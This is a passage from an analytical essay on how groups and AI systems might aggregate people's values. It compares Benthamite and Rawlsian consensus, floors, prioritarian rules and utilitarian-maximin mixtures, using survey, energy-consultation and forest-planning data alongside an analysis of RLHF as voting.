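The judgements of actions also give each country one rating from its religious citizens and one from its non-religious citizens, however few of either there are, which is a further problem. With equal weights, the 6 per cent of Georgians who are not religious have as much say over what permissiveness implies as the 78 per cent of Czechs who are not. The labels are also misleading. In Azerbaijan, non-religious citizens rate adoption slightly lower than religious ones, at −0.85 against −0.83, so the country's "permissiveness" counts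 more heavily against adoption than its "religiosity". Religious Germans rate adoption higher, at 0.20, than non-religious Poles, at −0.20. A system that followed a country's ranking of the two labels without checking its ratings of actions could easily get its citizens' views wrong.

### A consensus with nothing in it

The 2024 paper also treats individuals as members. Its data come from 795 participants in a 2020 consultation on energy policy in Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality. Each participant divided 100 points among six policy options and gave written reasons. Other researchers had used the points and reasons to estimate how each participant ranked five values and which values they considered relevant to each option (1 for relevant, 0 for irrelevant).

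The most common link, made by 45.2 per cent of participants, was between leadership and the option of letting the municipality take charge. Another common link, made by 39.6 per cent, was between self-determination and residents generating their own energy. No link had a majority, so the Benthamite consensus is 0 for all thirty combinations of value and option. Taken literally, this result means the group thinks none of its values has any bearing on any of the policies. At p = ∞ every entry is 0.5, which is equally uninformative. Only p = 2 preserves the participants' answers, because its entries are the percentages themselves.

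Each zero is the correct result of a majority vote on that link, and the average participant made fewer than three of the thirty links. The result is still useless, because the consultation was held to find the few links that people did make.

Lera-Leri and colleagues also measured how moving the consensus towards the group's outliers affects everyone else. For the ranking of the five values, going from p = 1 to p = ∞ cuts the largest gap between a participant and the consensus from three places to two, and raises the average gap by only 8 per cent. For the links between values and options, the largest gap falls from 1 to 0.5, but the average rises from less than 0.1 to 0.5. The first trade-off looks reasonable, but the second leaves every participant equally far from the consensus.

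### Several agreements instead of one

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues gave up on finding a single consensus. In their method, each member has two limits, one on how far an agreement may depart from her ratings of actions and one on how far it may depart from her weights on values.

1. Every member starts with her own ratings and weights.
2. Two members form a link if the distance between them is below both members' limits, for ratings and for weights.
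3. In each round, every member moves a little towards the members she has links with, and a little in the direction that raises her own utility.
4. Members who have drifted too far apart lose their link, and members who have come close enough gain one.
5. Eventually each set of connected members settles on one shared value system.

Under standard mathematical conditions, a set of members settles on the value system with the largest sum of their utilities. The method therefore still adds up utilities within the group, even though it changes who is in it.

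The limits also protect members less than they seem to. The formula at step 4 compares members' current positions with each other, not with where they began. Suppose five people with equal weights start at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and all have a limit of 1.5. Each is linked to the next, so they move together and can all end up at 2. The first and last have then moved 2 from their original views, further than the 1.5 they were willing to go.

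Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues applied the method to the European survey and to 876 participants in the Dutch consultation. They gave all members the same limits on how far they would compromise, based on the distances between pairs of members in the data. They did not ask members for their own limits.

| Limits set at | Groups in the energy data | Groups of European countries |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter of distances | 45 | 11 |
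| Median distance | 8 | 2 |
| Highest quarter of distances | 3 | 1 |
| Largest distance | 1 | not tested |

With limits at the median distance, the countries divide into a mostly Western European group and a mostly Eastern European one that also includes Italy and Portugal. Religiosity's judgement of adoption is 0.11 in one group and −0.62 in the other. The single Benthamite consensus of −0.288 lies between them and describes neither. (The paper states that the more religious group rates adoption and divorce higher, but the national figures show the opposite, so the labels on its two sets of results appear to be the wrong way round.)

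The published figure of −0.62 depends heavily on Georgia. Because utilities here are scaled squared distances, a weighted average gives the largest sum. In that average, a country that gives religiosity the weight w has an influence of 1 ÷ (1 − w)² over the group's judgement of each action in terms of religiosity. This is about 278 for Georgia, whose weight is 0.94, and less than 9 for Italy, whose weight is 0.66. If the group consists of the seventeen countries above 0.5, Georgia has nearly half of the total influence, and the formula gives −0.61, close to the published figure. A plain average of the seventeen would be −0.51. A small country with an extreme weight can therefore dominate its group.

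Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report that splitting members into groups gives them substantially higher utilities than a single consensus does. Some improvement is inevitable, because a member alone in a group agrees with it perfectly, and with the tightest limits many groups in the energy data had only one member. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) discourage needless groups. They divide the average error in representing people's preferences by the difference between the two most similar groups and look for a low ratio, so an extra group has to be distinct from the others to be worth adding. But they assume that people nearly agree on what each value means and differ only in how much they care about it, whereas in the European data religious citizens' ratings of adoption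 run from −0.83 in Azerbaijan to 0.54 in Iceland.

Whether several agreements are useful depends on the decision. Countries can have different divorce laws, and an AI system can treat different users differently. Súdwest-Fryslân could perhaps vary its policy by district, as Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest, if people with similar values live near one another. But it has to make a single decision about whether to become a major energy supplier. Of the eight groups in the energy data, one ranks that option first and another ranks it last, so the municipality would still need a rule for choosing between them.

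### Judging a consensus by its decisions

Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding our common moral values*, argue that closeness to people's values can be the wrong test of a consensus. They imagine two people who both put security first, but one wants widespread gun ownership and the other wants strict gun control. A consensus will also put security first, but may interpret it in a way that matches neither person's view.

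For cases where the available actions are few and known, they propose a principle of minimal decision divergence. Every value system implies a ranking of the actions. The group compares the ranking implied by each possible consensus with the rankings implied by its members' own values, and chooses the consensus with the smallest total distance from them. In the earlier example of the dam, which two of three people reject, this principle rules out the value system built from median weights and median ratings, because that system implies approving the dam.

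The principle would change little for adoption in the European data. If we weight each country's two judgements by its preference for each value, its overall verdict is the average opinion of its citizens. The median of the 34 verdicts is anywhere from −0.26 to −0.18, and the consensus value system with equal weights gives −0.17, just outside that range. The principle matters much more for the energy data. A table of zeros gives all six options the same score, but participants gave an average of 29 points to letting the municipality take charge and fewer than 5 to becoming a major supplier, so anyone who judged the consensus by its decisions would reject it.

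The principle still requires a choice of p. Abia and colleagues allow the group to add up the distances between rankings or to give extra weight to the largest, so the group must again choose between Benthamite and Rawlsian solutions, this time at the level of decisions. They also admit that they have no evidence that the calculation is practical, and suggest using a sample of actions when there are too many to consider. Relying on a sample is a serious limitation for an AI system that has to handle requests nobody anticipated, because two value systems can agree on every action in the sample for opposite reasons and then disagree about the next one.

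### Pooled comparisons in language models

Language models learn from a simpler kind of pooled judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a model's answers, and developers fit one set of scores to everybody's choices and train the model to produce answers that score highly. When people disagree, this amounts to voting by Borda count, which ranks each answer by the share of its comparisons that it wins. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) shows that other ways of fitting the scores correspond to other voting rules, so developers are choosing a rule even if they don't mean to. Borda count does not always find the answer with the largest total utility, because strength of feeling affects the result only through people's inconsistency. Suppose 60 per cent of users prefer answer x to answer y by 0.1 units of utility, and 40 per cent prefer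 y by 1 unit. In the standard model of such choices, a user picks x with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × gap)), where the gap is her utility for x minus her utility for y, and a larger β means that people choose more consistently. With β at 10, the 60 per cent pick y often enough that x wins only 44 per cent of comparisons, and y, which has the larger total, ranks first. With β at 50, they almost always pick x, which ranks first with 60 per cent of comparisons despite its smaller total.

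Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the worst-case shortfall by a method's distortion, the highest possible ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average the method achieves. If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about β ÷ 2, because populations with different utilities can produce the same pattern of choices. The standard method's distortion is at least about β, and it can grow exponentially with β when developers require the model to stay close to its original behaviour, as they usually do. Nash learning, which looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats in a majority of comparisons, achieves the limit of about β ÷ 2 even with that requirement. These are worst cases, and the loss for real users may be much smaller. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026)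 points out that the guarantee covers the average over all users but not subgroups, so a model can come as close to the largest total as comparisons allow and still serve some users very badly.

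## Protecting minorities while keeping the sum

A group that finds policy A too hard on the fifth person can keep the sum but restrict the options it is applied to, change how each person's utility enters the total, or add a term for whoever is worst off. In the five-person example, A gives utilities of 10, 10, 10, 10 and 1, B gives 8, 8, 8, 8 and 6, C gives everyone 7, and D gives 11, 11, 11, 0 and 0.

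### A floor

A floor is a minimum utility that every person must have before the group maximises the sum. A floor of 5 rules out A, because the fifth person gets only 1, and D, because two people get nothing. B has a larger total than C, so the group chooses B. Compared with A, total welfare falls from 41 to 38, and the fifth person's utility rises from 1 to 6.

When everyone is at or above the floor, the rule still ranks policies by their total. A policy giving four people 8.5 and the fifth person 5 would have a total of 39 and beat B, although the worst-off person would have one unit less. If anyone falls below the floor, no gain to the others can make up for it. A policy giving four people 20 and the fifth person 4.9 would lose to B despite a total of 84.9. This sharp cutoff is hard to defend if utility measures happiness, because a life at 4.9 is barely different from one at 5. It makes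 more sense where the floor marks a real threshold, such as enough food to stay healthy.

The group also has to decide what to do when no policy reaches the floor. With a floor of 7.5, all four policies fail. If the group picks the policy whose worst-off person does best, it gets C. If it picks the policy with the smallest total shortfall, it gets B. If it minimises the number of people below the floor, A and B tie with one each, and A wins because its sum is higher.

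### Extra weight for the badly off

Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it is. A prioritarian group ranks options by

W = f(u1) + f(u2) + ... + f(un)

where f always rises but gets flatter as utility increases. Economists call rules of this form generalized utilitarian, and Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999) survey the axioms that lead to them. The square root is one such f (it belongs to the family that runs from the sum to maximin), and it puts B narrowly ahead of A, by 13.76 to 13.65. Diminishing marginal utility makes a pound worth less to the rich. Here the group goes further, and gives a unit of utility itself less weight when it goes to someone who already has a lot.

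Derek Parfit gave the best-known defence of this view in a 1991 lecture. Someone who values equality for its own sake has to say that cutting everyone in B down to 6 would be better in one respect, even though four people lose and nobody gains. A prioritarian sees nothing good in it. She wants to help the fifth person because that person has little, and would want to help just as much if the other four did not exist. The rule also avoids the jump that a floor creates, since a person at 4.9 gets only slightly more weight than a person at 5.

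The main objection is that, under risk, a prioritarian group can act against everyone's expected interest. Suppose the five people will draw lots to decide who takes the fifth person's place. Each then expects 8.2 from A and 7.6 from B, so all five prefer A. But whoever loses the draw, the square roots add up to 13.65 under A and 13.76 under B, so the group chooses B.

The group could instead apply f to each person's expected utility. A then scores 5 × √8.2, or about 14.3, against 13.8 for B, so the group prefers A, as its members do. But the group knows it will regret this choice once the lots are drawn, because one person will then have a utility of 1, and the same rule will rank that result below the outcome of B.

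This difficulty extends beyond the square root. Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023), in *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, require the group's ranking to respect dominance over risk and dominance over individuals. Together with some other weak assumptions, these conditions imply ranking options by the sum of expected utilities. Harsanyi's theorem had already posed a similar problem for anyone who departs from the sum. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, credit his two papers with opening the way to a theory of social welfare under uncertainty.

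A prioritarian can reply that the lottery does nothing for the person who loses it, so the group should care about how people end up. This reply is fair when several people's interests conflict, but Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve pointed out in 2009 that prioritarians have the same problem when only one person is involved. Suppose a doctor can give a patient a utility of 5 for certain, or an even chance of 10 or 1. The gamble has an expected utility of 5.5, and the patient wants it. A prioritarian doctor who ranks options by the expected square root of utility gets 2.24 for the certain outcome and 2.08 for the gamble, and so refuses, although no one else's claims could justify refusing.

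I think this objection succeeds if the numbers are von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities, which already include the patient's caution about risk. If the numbers instead measure welfare in Bentham's sense, and people rank gambles by the expected square root of their welfare, the patient refuses the gamble too and all five prefer B. In that case the group is only adding up its members' utilities, as Harsanyi recommended.

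### Adding the minimum to the sum

A group can also combine Bentham's rule with maximin directly:

W = s × (sum of utilities) + (1 − s) × (lowest utility)

where s is between 0 and 1. The four policies score as follows.

| Policy | Using the sum | Using the average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 + 40s | 1 + 7.2s |
| B | 6 + 32s | 6 + 1.6s |
| C | 7 + 28s | 7 |
| D | 33s | 6.6s |

With the sum, the group chooses C when s is below 0.25, B when it is between 0.25 and 0.625, and A when it is higher. Everyone's utility has a weight of s, and the worst-off person's has a further 1 − s, for a total of 1, so a unit for her counts 1/s times as much as a unit for anyone else. The group switches from A to B when her units count more than 1.6 times as much as other people's, and from B to C when they count more than 4 times as much. The same thresholds of 1.6 and 4 came up earlier, when the group did not know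 how much the fifth person's units were worth.

For a group of fixed size, the total and the average always rank policies the same way when used alone, but they can rank them differently when used in a mixture. With the average, B overtakes C at s = 0.625, and A overtakes B only at about 0.893. At s = 0.7, A scores 29 and B scores 28.4 with the total, so the group chooses A. With the average, A scores 6.04 and B scores 7.12, so it chooses B. Giving "70 per cent weight to Bentham" therefore does not settle which policy the group should adopt unless it also specifies whether to use the total or the average.

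The gap widens as the group grows. At s = 0.5, the version with the sum counts the worst-off person twice at any group size, while the version with the average counts her six times in a group of five and 1,001 times in a town of 1,000.

### The forest at Lycksele

This fault affected a published method for combining judgements. The data come from Lycksele, a town in northern Sweden where people use the surrounding forest for timber, reindeer herding, conservation and recreation. In *Aggregation of preferences in participatory forest planning with multiple criteria*, Nordström, Romero and colleagues asked representatives of each interest to compare criteria for judging forest plans. Seven recreationists returned completed forms comparing five criteria in pairs, on a scale where 9 means the first criterion is overwhelmingly more important than the second and 1/9 means the reverse.

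Salas-Molina and colleagues used these seven people's answers to test mixtures of the Benthamite consensus, which minimises total disagreement, and the Rawlsian one, which minimises the largest disagreement. The Benthamite term was 184.17 at its lowest, because it adds up seven people's disagreements over every comparison, whereas the Rawlsian term was 4, because it is a single disagreement on a single comparison. Giving the two terms equal weight produced exactly the Benthamite consensus.

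The averages they report show why. The Benthamite consensus leaves one person 6 away from the group on some comparison. Cutting that gap to 4 raises total disagreement from about 184.2 to about 197.4. An equal mixture gives both changes the same weight, so the increase of about 13.2 outweighs the reduction of 2.

Nordström and colleagues had also mixed the two principles, but they measured the most dissatisfied person's disagreement over all the comparisons together. For the recreationists this was between 23.6 and 26, and the total was between 130 and 158. With the two terms closer in size, the consensus did change, at a weight of about a half. Cutting the most dissatisfied person's disagreement by 2.4, from 26 to 23.6, raised the total by the same amount. Both studies used the same seven people's answers and weighted the principles equally, but whether the minority had any influence depended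 on how each study defined the minority's disagreement.

To correct the imbalance, Salas-Molina and colleagues first find the best value that each term can reach on its own. They then divide each term by its best value before adding them:

(total disagreement) ÷ 184.17 + (largest disagreement) ÷ 4

The Benthamite consensus now scores 1 + 6/4 = 2.5. The consensus with a largest gap of 4 scores about 1.07 + 1 = 2.07, which is lower, so the group adopts it.

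| Consensus | Largest disagreement | Average disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Benthamite | 6 | 1.05 |
| Equal mixture, unadjusted | 6 | 1.05 |
| Equal mixture, re-weighted | 4 | 1.13 |
| Rawlsian | 4 | 3.03 |

The re-weighted consensus protects the most dissatisfied person as well as the Rawlsian one does, with total disagreement only 7 per cent above the minimum. The purely Rawlsian consensus is only one of many solutions with the same largest disagreement, and its much higher average disagreement brings no benefit.

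But re-weighting the two terms to similar sizes does not make the two principles equally important. Suppose we treat the four policies in the same way, dividing each sum by 41 and each lowest utility by 7, the best values available. A scores 1.14, B 1.78 and C 1.85, so the group chooses C, whereas it would choose B using an equal mixture of the raw sum and the minimum. A unit of utility for the worst-off person now counts nearly seven times (1 + 41/7) as much as a unit for anyone else. For positive utilities, this ratio is always at least one more than the number of people, because the lowest utility cannot exceed the average. The procedure therefore puts the group close to maximin, although it looks neutral. The weights also depend on the options available, so a new proposal could change them.

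### Why anyone should accept a mixture

Several economists have derived mixtures from axioms, so mixtures need not be arbitrary compromises. In *The ignorant observer*, Gajdos and Kandil (2007) return to Harsanyi's impartial observer. They think that giving her an equal chance of being each person assumes too much about how she should respond to ignorance, and that Rawls assumed too much in the other direction. Their observer treats every set of probabilities as possible.

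Two of Gajdos and Kandil's conditions lead the observer to rank policies by a mixture that gives weight s to the average and 1 − s to the minimum. The first is anonymity. Under the second, combining two arrangements is no improvement if they have the same worst case and she is indifferent between them. At s = 0.7, for example, she behaves as if she had a 0.14 probability of being each of five people and a further 0.3 probability of being the worst-off person. The value of s depends on how much she dislikes uncertainty. Gajdos and Kandil conclude that impartiality alone cannot settle the dispute between Harsanyi and Rawls.

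They argue for a value strictly between the extremes. A purely Rawlsian observer would be at least as willing to be the worst-off person for certain as to remain ignorant of who she is, which seems absurd. A purely Benthamite observer has no reason to toss a coin to decide whether Ann or Ben gets the single dose of medicine in Peter Diamond's example. The mixture gives a reason, because the toss gives each of them an expected utility of ½, while giving the dose to Ann leaves Ben with 0.

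Gajdos and Kandil also describe a case where this answer fails. Suppose Cleo will get nothing whatever happens. The minimum is then 0 with or without the toss, so the rule again ranks tossing and simply giving Ann the dose equally. Ben loses his claim to a fair chance because a third person is as badly off as he would be. They admit that Simon Grant and colleagues have a deeper answer to Diamond, which distinguishes a lottery over what happens from a lottery over who one is and leads to a transformed sum like the prioritarian's.

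Their theorem scales everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 before mixing, as relative utilitarianism does. On that scale the group chooses A from our table when s is above about 0.35 and B when it is below, and it never chooses C. The first three people have 7 under C, which is their lowest utility on the list, so the scaling gives them 0. The scaled minimum therefore protects whoever gets least of what they could have had, who may not be the person with the worst life.

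Bossert and Kamaga (2018), in *An axiomatization of the mixed utilitarian–maximin social welfare orderings*, instead derive the whole class of mixtures from conditions on how a group ranks lists of utilities. An advantage of mixtures over the square-root rule is that they do not depend on where zero is. Adding 10 to everyone's utility under every policy raises all the mixture scores equally, whereas it switches the square-root rule's choice from B back to A. But mixtures violate separability, because people whom a choice doesn't affect can change which option is better, as Cleo's case shows.

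Schneider and Kim (2020), in *The utilitarian–maximin social welfare function and anomalies in social choice*, derive the mixture in another way and argue that it explains experiments in which people's choices for a group violate the standard theory. This evidence describes how people choose but gives a group no further reason to choose that way. *The Mixed Bentham-Rawls Intertemporal Choice Criterion and Rawls’ Just Savings Principle* applies the mixture to generations and proves that it leaves a smaller gap between the poorest and richest generations than a sum that discounts the future. Part of that advantage may come from the discounting, which Bentham's rule does not require.

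### Cost, protection and control

The repairs look alike in the five-person example because B is a convenient compromise, but they differ in Scanlon's transmitter room case. Suppose again that everyone starts with a utility of 1,001, that leaving Jones in agony costs him 1,000, and that each viewer gains 0.001 from an uninterrupted match. The last column gives the audience size at which each rule would leave Jones in agony.

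| Rule | Choice among the four policies | Loss in total welfare | Audience needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | A | 0 | 1 million |
| Sum of square roots | B | 3 | 1.94 million |
| Half the sum, half the minimum | B | 3 | 2 million |
| Half the average, half the minimum | C | 6 | No audience is large enough |
| Sum with a floor of 5 | B | 3 | No audience is large enough |

The square-root rule and the mixture with the sum only double the number of viewers needed to justify leaving Jones where he is, and World Cup audiences are far larger than that. A steeper curve would raise the number further but sacrifice more total welfare in other cases. Someone who thinks that no audience could justify leaving him there needs a floor or a mixture that uses the average.

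The mixture with the average can impose very large total losses for a small gain to the worst-off person. In a town of 1,000, it would take up to about one unit from each of the other 999 people to give her one unit, provided they all stayed better off than she is. It also protects only one person. If a second worker is trapped beside Jones, and Jones is beyond rescue, leaving the second worker there doesn't lower the minimum, so an audience of just over a million is enough to justify leaving him in agony. The square-root rule gives him the same protection as Jones. A floor protects everyone who would otherwise fall below it, but since Jones is already below it and cannot be rescued, the second worker's fate depends on what the group does when it cannot meet the floor.

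The loss in total welfare also depends on which options are available. Rigobon found that more complex prediction models could improve both the total and the worst-off person's result. A group that dislikes the trade-off between A and B might do better to look for a fifth policy than to argue about s.

Each of these rules contains a number that, in most of the literature, one person chooses. For Rigobon, the number reflects the designer's aversion to risk, and for Gajdos and Kandil, the observer's aversion to uncertainty. Neither aversion seems a good reason to give the fifth person more or less, and attitudes to risk explained little of what people chose in the experiments by Weidinger and colleagues.

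At Lycksele the user of the method chose the parameter. Nordström and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because planners could present several compromises without the sensitive step of changing the weights of the different interests. But changing the parameter also shifts influence from one side to another, less visibly than changing the weights does. Nordström, Öhman and Eriksson (2012), in *Approaches for Aggregating Preferences in Participatory Forest Planning*, say that the way a group combines preferences should be equitable and transparent, so that people trust it.

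A floor is easier to discuss openly than s or the shape of a curve, because people can describe the life it guarantees. Its exact level also matters less in our example, where a wide range of floors leads to B. A group that prefers a mixture can at least publish what each option gives up. González-Pachón and Romero propose measuring how far a compromise departs from each principle, which they call the principle's "degree of sacrifice". Moving from A to B lowers total welfare by 3 units and raises the worst-off person's welfare by 5, while moving from B to C lowers the total by another 3 and raises hers by only 1. Members can debate those figures without knowing what s is. If they do use s, they should choose its value before they see the policies, because a chairman who has read the table can get B by proposing 0.6 and A by proposing 0.65.
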